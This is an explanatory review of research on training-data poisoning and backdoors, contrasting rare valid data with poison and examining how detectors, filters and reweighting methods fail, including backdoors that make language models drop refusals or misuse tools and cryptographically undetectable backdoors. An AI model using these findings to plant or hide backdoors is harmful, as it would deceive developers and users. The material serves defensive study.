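Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, model both the information lost from rare clean data and the influence of poison when a learner cuts off extreme values at a threshold τ. As τ rises, the information loss shrinks as τ^(−β), while the poison's influence grows as ετ^γ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Balancing the two gives an extra error proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If β and γ are both 1, halving the poison halves the extra error, whereas without heavy tails it would normally cut it to a quarter. When more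 of the signal is in rare examples, β is smaller and the best available compromise is worse. The paper studies a model's overall quality, not backdoors, so its exponents don't predict how many triggers would survive a given threshold.

### Smaller groups pay more

Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the increase in the probability that the model gives its recorded label when the example is in the training set:

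mem = Pr[correct when trained with it] − Pr[correct when trained without it].

Some techniques limit memorisation, for instance to protect privacy or to make a model smaller, and how much accuracy a group loses as a result depends on how much data it has. Feldman considers a problem with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and an algorithm whose memorisation of any example can't exceed 0.5. A group with 50,000 training examples loses about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while a group with the same structure but 10,000 examples loses about 3.5 points. The loss also grows with the number of distinct subpopulations in a group, so two groups of equal size can lose different amounts.

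### Testing the argument on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs with 100 labels) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection). They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other datasets, using a random 70% of the training set for each network. To estimate how much an image was memorised, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Measuring this directly would have required retraining repeatedly without each image. They used the same comparison to estimate how much each training image helped with each test image.

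About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorised images included outliers and mislabelled images as well as atypical examples.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably raised accuracy on one test image with the same label. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, where the digits vary little, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

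They removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the model. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. A developer who checked only overall accuracy might accept the overall drop in exchange for a cleaner dataset.

Some of these pairs are artefacts of how researchers collected the data. The training images with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these linked similar images from different sources.

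In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang took activations from the layer before the output of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Just 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. They conclude that the network had already moved memorised images close to others of the same class. A filter that uses these activations might therefore pass a rare image that the network has trained on, but it might still flag the image, because an image can be on the right side of a class boundary and far from the class average. The earlier training doesn't help a detector that screens new inputs, because the network hasn't trained on them.

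Later papers disagree about what the memorisation score measures. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares it with a network's ability to learn random labels attached to images, and finds no correlation on CIFAR-100. The paper points out that two similar images unlike anything else in the dataset can both score low, because each makes the other predictable. It also argues that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked. This weakens the case for using the score to find rare data, but the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 after removing images is the same however the score is interpreted. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the benefit of memorisation may extend further than Feldman's model assumes, because memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations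 of features.

### Whether counts separate rare data from poison

Poisoned examples are rare too. A defender could recognise them by their number if an attack needed more or fewer examples than any group of valid inputs contains.

In an October 2025 study, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 language models, varying the model size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents.

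The 250 documents that planted the gibberish trigger worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every model, the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200. A rise of 50 already indicated noticeably damaged output.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, showed the same pattern. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse its tools. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

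The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor varies with the behaviour. In a single run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 documents planted only a weak backdoor for a more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and didn't establish whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

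Valid groups occur at all of these sizes. *CCNet* (2019) extracted text in 174 languages from one month's snapshot of the web. English had 706 million documents, but only 130 of the languages had more than 1,000, which left 44 with 1,000 or fewer. A rule that deleted every group of up to 1,000 documents would remove the 250 poisoned documents and also those 44 languages. A lower limit would spare more languages, but the attacker could add documents until the poisoned group exceeded it. Many valid subpopulations in Feldman's model have only one example, far fewer than these attacks need.

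A group's share of the dataset is no better than its count for telling valid data from poisoned data. All of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large training corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). In the CelebA experiment, the poisoned photographs and the photographs of blond men had almost equal shares.

Counting also requires the defender to know what to count. A web page can be grouped by language, topic, format or website, and it may be common by one measure and rare by another. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents form a group because they share a trigger that the defender doesn't know.

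A developer could instead limit how much a model learns from any one example, without trying to identify the poison. Feldman notes that this can make predictions robust against data poisoning. But it also limits memorisation, so the model loses accuracy on rare subpopulations even when its training data contains no poison.

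## Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

The number of poisoned examples doesn't separate them from rare but valid data, and neither does their share of the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing else in the data does so either, unless the defender assumes something about clean data or about the attack. Their argument has three premises:

1. A trigger is a feature, meaning a property that some inputs have and others lack. "Contains a white square" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears".
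2. Natural features can change a model's predictions in the same way as a trigger.
3. Nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, so a defender can't look up whether a feature belongs in clean data.

They conclude that detecting poisoned examples is an ill-defined task until the defender adds an assumption.

To support the second premise, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, and "cat" is the right label for them, so a person checking the training set might see nothing wrong.

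Natural features can work as triggers without any poisoning. An ordinary ImageNet model tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a photograph of another object. Earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". The antlers are the stronger example, because "deer" is the wrong answer for a frog with antlers, while "tennis ball" correctly names something in the altered photograph.

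Suppose that cat owners had photographed their pets in hats, and that their pictures matched the attacker's pixel for pixel. A detector that receives only the dataset would get the same input whether the pictures came from the owners or the attacker, so it would have to give the same output. It would either delete the owners' valid photographs or keep the attacker's poisoned ones, and neither a better score nor a faster computer could prevent that.

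A defender can still detect triggers by assuming that they differ from natural features in some particular way, and some of these assumptions are fairly safe. For example, hundreds of natural photographs are unlikely to share an identical black square in the same corner. But an attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that violates it, and rare valid data can happen to violate it too.

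### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds of assumption behind earlier defences and a way in which each fails:

| Assumption | Defences that use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the activations | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that doesn't separate |
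| The trigger has a known form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for small triggers | A hat breaks the size limit and still looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Some clean-label attacks use poison that does help |
| Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison are enough for good accuracy | Ensembles of models trained on separate parts of the data | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

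The assumption about well-supported features conflicts with Feldman's long-tail argument. Defences that rely on it guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a fixed number of training examples. If that number is 50, a guaranteed prediction can't depend on any particular 50 valid examples either. The defence therefore can't guarantee a prediction that the model gets right only because of 50 photographs of a rare group. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods keep competitive accuracy only when they guard against a small number of poisoned examples.

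### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They prefer this assumption because it is tied to the attack's success. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

They define strength as the gain from one more training example that carries the feature. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The output is a margin, the model's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is then

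s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

In one experiment, researchers put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave those images the attacker's label, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Models trained on more images with the square had a higher margin on other images with the square, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

An effective attack has to raise g from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so the strength s(k) must be large somewhere in between. This doesn't show at which k the strength is large, or that every natural feature is weaker there. The assumption is more specific, because it compares features that appear in the same number of examples, at the point where the training set contains a fixed share of those examples, usually half.

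A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute its strength directly. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use datamodels, which approximate the result of training as a sum. For each example z, they fit one weight per training example, so that

expected output on z ≈ sum of the weights w_z(i) over the examples i in the training subset.

All the subsets are the same size, so adding an example with the feature means leaving out one without it. A feature's strength is therefore roughly the average weight of the examples that carry it minus the average weight of the rest, averaged over every z that carries the feature. If the datamodels are accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin, the set of examples that maximises this quantity is exactly the poisoned set.

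Finding that set exactly would take too long, so the method searches for it by repeatedly swapping examples in and out. Each experiment required training 100,000 models, which took only about a day on 16 graphics processors because the networks and images were small.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method in eight settings on CIFAR-10. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set, or 20% in the second setting, and retrained:

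| Attack | Poisoned share | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean share of the removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% | at least 85% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% | at least 75% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% | at least 85% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% | at least 50% |
| Clean-label, images also perturbed | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% | at least 85% |
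| Clean-label, images also perturbed | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% | at least 50% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% | at least 50% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% | no minimum |

The last column follows from the removal rate and the poisoned share. Accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

In the second setting, the assumption at first failed because a random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made almost no difference. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Using subsets of 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing this.

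In the researchers' own implementation, spectral signatures left attack success at 74% or more in three of the four dirty-label settings. Inverse self-paced learning reduced attack success further than the new method in six of the eight settings and kept higher clean accuracy in all of them, but it left attack success at 26% in the final setting. The strongest-feature assumption therefore isn't always the best one, though it worked against a wider range of attacks.

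### Strong features in rare data

Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature. Adding one more picture of the breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while adding one more picture with sky or grass in it changes little. Feldman's argument likewise assumes that a single example from a rare subpopulation improves predictions for the rest of that subpopulation. A method that removes the strongest features may therefore remove the rare examples from which a model learns most.

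In the settings with 1.5% poison, the method deleted 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At most 750 of these were poisoned, so at least 4,250 were clean. The paper reports accuracy over all clean test images, not for separate groups, so a small overall loss could hide a large loss for a rare group, as it did when Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from CIFAR-100.

The way the method handles set size could make this worse. Because the defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, the method searches for sets of ten different sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. It runs the search 1,000 times at each size, and every time an image is in a set of size k, its score rises by 1/k. If a breed had ten pictures and the search found them in every run at size 10, each picture would score 100. If 750 poisoned images dominated the search at all the other sizes, they would score about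 9 each. Both scores are far above the dataset average of 0.2, so the method would delete both groups.

A breed with ten pictures could plausibly score higher than the trigger when the measure uses random halves of the data. Each half contains about five of the breed's pictures, and adding a sixth may still help a lot. It also contains about 375 of the 750 poisoned images, so adding another may help little, as in the second setting. By this measure, each poisoned copy becomes weaker as the attacker plants more of them, while a rare group stays strong because it has few examples.

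### Backdoors that nobody planted

The tennis ball and the antlers are isolated examples, but a 2022 survey looked for such features systematically. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. All the models had been trained normally on unpoisoned data. Forty classified images, fourteen classified text and two analysed computer programs.

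The researchers took 20 published attacks as templates and searched each model for a trigger of the same kind. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, changed the output to a chosen class for 94% of the 50,000 validation images. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar trigger-like weaknesses in language models for computer code.

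Most of these weaknesses seem to come from the training data. In the survey, triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 models were tested on five others with different architectures. On those five, most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the weaker ones still changed about half of the predictions. The models had probably learned the same superficial patterns from the same pictures.

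Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that a model was attacked, so scanners that search models for triggers may report clean models as backdoored. They may also miss natural triggers, since the best existing scanner in the survey found only 65. STRIP, which checks inputs at run time, also did poorly. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, in 17 of 20 models it missed at least a fifth of the images with a natural patch trigger.

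The survey found its triggers by optimisation, with access to the model, and most of the resulting patches are unlikely to appear in a photograph by chance. In one category, the trigger replaces half of the picture with part of another object, which might change a person's answer too. The results show that ordinary training produces the same behaviour as poisoning, but they do not show that valid inputs often contain these triggers. The word "tomatoes" is an exception, because an honest reviewer may well use it.

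One kind of planted trigger, which slightly bends the lines in an image, had no good natural counterpart. The closest natural versions worked only 32% of the time on average. According to the survey, such distortions don't occur in real scenes. A defender could treat them as suspicious, but an attacker can choose a different kind of trigger.

Language models have many natural triggers by design. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" and note that a model responds to countless such instructions. They conclude that searching for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives, and that the defender has to know what the attacker wants to achieve.

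That conclusion is too strong for defenders who have the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues removed poisoned data without knowing the attacker's goal, although they had to make a different assumption. Hughes and colleagues consider a defender who receives a finished model and never sees the training data.

Hughes and colleagues could not reliably identify planted triggers, even when they knew what behaviour the triggers were meant to cause. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, some of which stopped refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and then tried thousands of tokens on each model. The scan often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens also removed refusals, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. Two prompt-optimisation methods never recovered the planted trigger. A different scan of the vocabulary, which also measured how much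 each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered it 42% of the time. The other tokens that remove refusals are also dangerous for the defender, whether or not anyone planted them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor better than one who only supplies data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. They prove two results about whether the bank could discover this, and in both an "efficient" algorithm is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem:

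- If the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers, a backdoor can be present in any classifier without an efficient algorithm finding even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. This holds as long as secure digital signatures exist.
- If the bank can also read the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, for two specific training methods. Both produce networks with a single hidden layer.

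The result for full access relies on a different assumption for each method. One is that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The other is that Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether data varies unusually along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates, is hard. This follows if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network.

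The guarantee covers every efficient algorithm, including those that compute outlier scores on activations. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral methods must fail against these backdoors unless they solve the underlying problem. The guarantee concerns a defender who has the model but no input with the trigger, so it doesn't rule out a run-time detector flagging a triggered input as unusual.

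Later results cover larger networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some deep networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell the backdoored version from the clean one. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give almost the same output. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and limits on later layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee based on Sparse PCA to types of pretrained image classifiers used in practice.

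Recent advances in breaking cryptography have left these assumptions standing:

| Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure digital signatures exist | Standing. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough |
| Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | Standing, with new theoretical support for unstructured lattices |
| Sparse PCA and planted clique are hard | Still widely believed |

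Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The theorem on signatures requires only that some secure scheme exists, so it still holds if other schemes are broken.

The problems behind Continuous Learning With Errors use unstructured lattices, and the recently reported attack concerns a different kind. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews such incidents, Anthropic found a faster quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. It found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case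 for those systems.

The theorems apply less readily to poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that a backdoor planted by poisoning would be undetectable in their sense, because spectral defences work against many such attacks. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attacks that work only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples teaches a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with m such examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

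Kaneko's result helps only a defender who already has labelled examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't resolve the example of the cats in hats, because a defender who recovers the rule "contains a hat" still doesn't know whether an attacker put the hats there.

### What could mark a trigger as malicious

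One reply to the indistinguishability argument is that triggers differ from natural features in something other than their statistics. Several criteria could define malicious special-casing, and they disagree about the cases above:

| Criterion | Hats pasted on cats | Tennis ball | Request for Spanish | Where a defender could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: somebody means to misuse it | Yes | Only if somebody exploits it | No | Not in the data or the model |
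| Origin: an attacker planted it | Yes | No | No | Records of the data and the training |
| Wrong label in the training set | No | No | No | The example beside its label |
| Wrong answer when the feature is added | Yes | Arguable | No | The model's answer beside a correct one |
| Harm: an output that the defender has ruled out | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | No | The model's output |

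Identical models can be built with different intentions. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the secret behind their backdoor can also prove who trained a model, since nobody else can produce it. A company could hide such a secret either to sell access to an attack or to protect its property, and examining the weights would not reveal which.

A backdoor usually means a trigger that an attacker planted, but testing a model's behaviour can't establish where a trigger came from. Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier clean if it performs its task and isn't susceptible to a trigger that an attacker planted. They add that this condition depends only on behaviour, so two classifiers that agree on every input are either both clean or both not. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a model that learned to respond to tennis balls from ordinary photographs could agree on every input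 with one that an attacker taught to do so, yet only the second would contain a planted trigger. Records of where the data came from could distinguish the two models.

Wrong labels are easier to observe, but a defender who looks for them misses clean-label poison and also flags accidental labeling errors. Checking activations may be a poor substitute for checking labels. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker changes only the labels of existing photographs, and a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal features shows no visible gap between those photographs and the rest.

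At run time, the corresponding sign of a trigger is a wrong answer. The survey of natural backdoors uses this sign to define a backdoor. An accurate model has one if the same change to most inputs of a class makes the model give a chosen wrong answer, while a person would still classify the changed inputs as before. The definition deliberately leaves out how the backdoor arose, so it includes antlers and "tomatoes".

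A detector can partly test whether a suspicious feature is a trigger by copying it into other inputs and checking whether the model's answers change. But it needs a person or another reliable source to identify which answers are wrong. Even a wrong answer isn't enough to show that there is a trigger, because a model also makes mistakes on groups that were rare in its training data, as when a classifier labels a blond man "not blond".

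Hughes and colleagues use harm as their criterion when they set aside "Respond Spanish:" as a backdoor nobody needs to worry about. A detector can observe harm if the defender has specified in advance which outputs are unacceptable, such as instructions the model should have refused to give. An unusual but innocent request then passes if the answer is acceptable, however strange the request's activations are. The tokens that removed refusals even though nobody had planted them count as real problems under this criterion, but as false positives under a criterion based on origin.

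A defender who cares only about harm can sometimes repair a model without deciding where a trigger came from. In the survey, retraining a CIFAR-10 model on triggers generated during training reduced the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27% and accuracy from 93% to 91%. The survey doesn't report whether the loss in accuracy was spread evenly across the images or fell mostly on rare ones.

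## What poisoning filters do to minority data in experiments

Overall accuracy can hide a loss in one small group, so an experiment has to count deletions and errors for each group. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did this in their April 2025 study of CelebA and a second image collection. They tested both filters and methods that look for neglected examples to give them more weight. Both kinds of method confused rare valid data with poison.

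### The datasets and the attacks

The second collection, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of birds in front of land or water. A classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background usually gives the answer away. After the researchers had added poison for the backdoor attack, the training set looked like this:

| Group | Share of the training set |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 72.0% |
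| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| Poisoned pictures | 1.0% |

A model that has learned to rely on the background classifies most pictures correctly but fails on waterbirds on land, which appear in fewer than 60 training pictures. Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, reveals this failure.

The researchers tried three attacks. For the backdoor, they used the white square again and gave majority pictures the label of the smallest group's class, so a landbird on land became a "waterbird". For the subpopulation attack, they relabelled majority pictures in the same way but without a trigger, and raised the share of poison to 2%. For the clean-label attack, they slightly altered the pixels in pictures of waterbirds on land so that the model would misclassify a few chosen test images. They ran every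 experiment three times, and some results varied a lot between runs.

### Boosting rare data also boosts poison

Developers who want a model to work for small groups often don't know which examples belong to those groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) and GEORGE try to guess. JTT first trains a deliberately limited model and collects the examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears 100 times for Waterbirds and 50 times for CelebA. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, clusters the examples of each class by their activations, and then trains a second model, giving small clusters more influence.

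Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues counted which examples each method picked out for boosting:

| Method and data | Attack | Poisoned | Smallest group | Majority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Clean-label | 100.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
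| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

Both methods found the smallest group, as intended, and found the poison slightly more reliably. Landbirds on water, which are about three times as common as waterbirds on land, fell in between, at 35% to 39% for JTT.

To measure the damage, the researchers compared each method as designed with a version in which they removed the poisoned examples from the boosted set by hand. The poison stayed in the training data, but at its normal weight:

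| Method and data | Attack | Attack success, as designed | Attack success, poison not boosted | Worst-group accuracy, as designed | Worst-group accuracy, poison not boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 82.3% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Clean-label | 20.0% | 13.3% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
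| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

On CelebA, a backdoor that had almost no effect at normal weight worked nearly every time after JTT multiplied the poisoned examples. The clean-label result is much weaker evidence because that attack had five target images in each of three runs, so 20.0% and 13.3% differ by one image out of fifteen. The Waterbirds backdoor results also depend on the settings. With 2% poison instead of 1%, attack success under JTT averaged 59.8%, with a standard deviation of 45.9 points.

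JTT can also lose its benefit for the group it is meant to help. In a subpopulation attack on CelebA with 0.05% poison, worst-group accuracy was 81.7% under JTT and 43.3% under ordinary training. With 2% poison, the figures were 48.2% and 45.6%. The 2% poison reduced the targeted group's accuracy by 46.8% under JTT, but by only 0.3% under ordinary training.

GEORGE isn't a defence, but its result is directly relevant to detectors that use activations because its first stage resembles the activation clustering of Chen and colleagues, who treat an unusually small cluster as poison. In the Waterbirds experiment, the smallest cluster contained nearly all the poisoned pictures and nearly all the valid pictures of waterbirds on land, so a defender who deleted it would have removed both. Letting GEORGE choose the number of clusters by silhouette score didn't separate the two groups either.

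### What the theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues support these findings with a theorem, which they call an impossibility result. It concerns methods that rank examples by their loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the recorded label. The loss here is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that label.

The theorem starts from how flipping a label changes the probability a model gives it. Suppose a model with two possible answers gives "not blond" an average probability of 0.95 on photographs of men who aren't blond. If an attacker relabels some of these photographs "blond", the model gives their recorded label an average probability of only 0.05. In general, if the labels of a valid group have an average probability of p, poison made by flipping them has an average probability of 1 − p.

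The attacker takes examples from the easiest group, the one with the highest average probability, p_max. The theorem assumes that the model is more confident about this group than about any group of poisoned examples, which is reasonable if there is little poison. That means

p_max > 1 − p, and therefore 1 − p_max < p,

for every valid group. So poison made from the easiest group has a lower average probability than any valid group, including the minorities.

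An average says little about individual examples, so the theorem adds a condition on how much they vary. Let μ_c be the average probability for a valid group and μ_p that for the poison, and suppose that both have the same standard deviation σ and vary independently. If

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2,

then a randomly chosen valid example has a lower loss than a randomly chosen poisoned one with a probability above 1 − ε.

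For ε = 0.05, the square root is about 0.161, so σ can be at most about 8% of the gap between the two averages. This means the averages must be more than 12 standard deviations apart.

A loss threshold can easily separate poison from valid minority examples when the data meets the paper's condition, although the paper concludes that it will fail. Deleting everything above a cut-off halfway between the two groups' average losses would remove nearly all the poison and keep nearly all the minority examples, because Cantelli's inequality, which the proof uses, guarantees that at most about 2.5% of each group falls on the wrong side.

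The theorem does prove that poisoned examples have the highest loss, so any loss threshold low enough to include the minority also includes the poison. This is a problem for JTT-like methods that boost every example above a single threshold. Under the theorem's assumptions, a method could avoid it by boosting only examples with intermediate loss.

Real data probably doesn't meet the theorem's condition. In the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, JTT's first model misclassified 98.2% of the poison and 94.6% of the smallest group. With two classes, a misclassified example has a probability below 0.5 for its recorded label, so the average probabilities for the two groups can't be much more than 0.5 apart. To meet the condition, the standard deviation within each group would have to be about 4 percentage points or less, which would be remarkably uniform for photographs. If the spread is wider,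 the losses may overlap, and the theorem doesn't cover confusion caused by overlap. JTT records only whether the model classified each example correctly, so its results don't show whether the exact loss would have separated the two groups.

The theorem covers only label flipping without a trigger, and only poison from the easiest group. An experiment on CelebA suggests that the choice of group matters as much as the theorem implies. Under JTT, a backdoor made from photographs of men who weren't blond succeeded 97.7% of the time, while one made from photographs of blond men succeeded 0.1% of the time. The first model already tends to classify blond men as "not blond", so when they are relabelled that way, few of them count as errors for JTT to boost.

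### What EPIc deletes

EPIc estimates an example's effect on the model from its gradient, the change to the parameters that would reduce the loss on that example. It drops examples whose gradients are isolated.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds as on CelebA. Under all three attacks, filtering removed the smallest group about as fast as the poison, and it again removed landbirds on water at an intermediate rate. By the end, it had removed nearly all the poison and most of the smallest group.

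To see what this did to accuracy, the researchers compared EPIc as designed with a version that never deleted examples from the under-represented groups and one that deleted them as early as possible. These are the worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over three runs for the first two:

| Data and attack | Minority protected | EPIc as designed | Minority deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|
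| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% ± 2.5 | 55.8% ± 6.0 | 50.7% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% ± 3.0 | 55.3% ± 3.2 | 48.1% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label | 50.2% ± 2.0 | 43.5% ± 7.8 | 44.3% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% ± 3.2 | 40.5% ± 4.5 | 34.8% |

On CelebA, the 14-point fall for the worst-off group did not show up in overall accuracy, which was 93.9% with the minority protected and 94.0% without.

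The other results are less clear. On Waterbirds, the differences between the first two columns are small compared with the variation between runs. The CelebA figures come from a random tenth of the dataset, and the gap shrank as the researchers used more of it:

| Share of CelebA used | Minority protected | EPIc as designed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 points |
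| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 points |

On the full dataset, the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Blond men made up 0.9% of the photographs in both the smallest sample and the full dataset, but their number rose from about 150 to about 1,500. In a larger group, each example may have more others that resemble it and so be less isolated. Losing some pictures may also do less harm to a larger group. Deleting the minority as early as possible caused a 20-point drop on the smallest sample and an 8-point drop on the full dataset.

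The comparison may also make EPIc look worse than it is. The protected version still deletes poison and majority pictures, so the minority's share of the remaining data grows. This mildly boosts the minority, which makes the protected version a demanding standard for an ordinary filter. In another experiment with the full CelebA dataset, training without any filter gave worst-group accuracies of 41% to 47%, about the same as the 43.6% with EPIc. The training settings and the attack differed, so the match is only suggestive. But the largest part of the problem for blond men seems to exist before any filtering, and EPIc at least does not fix it.

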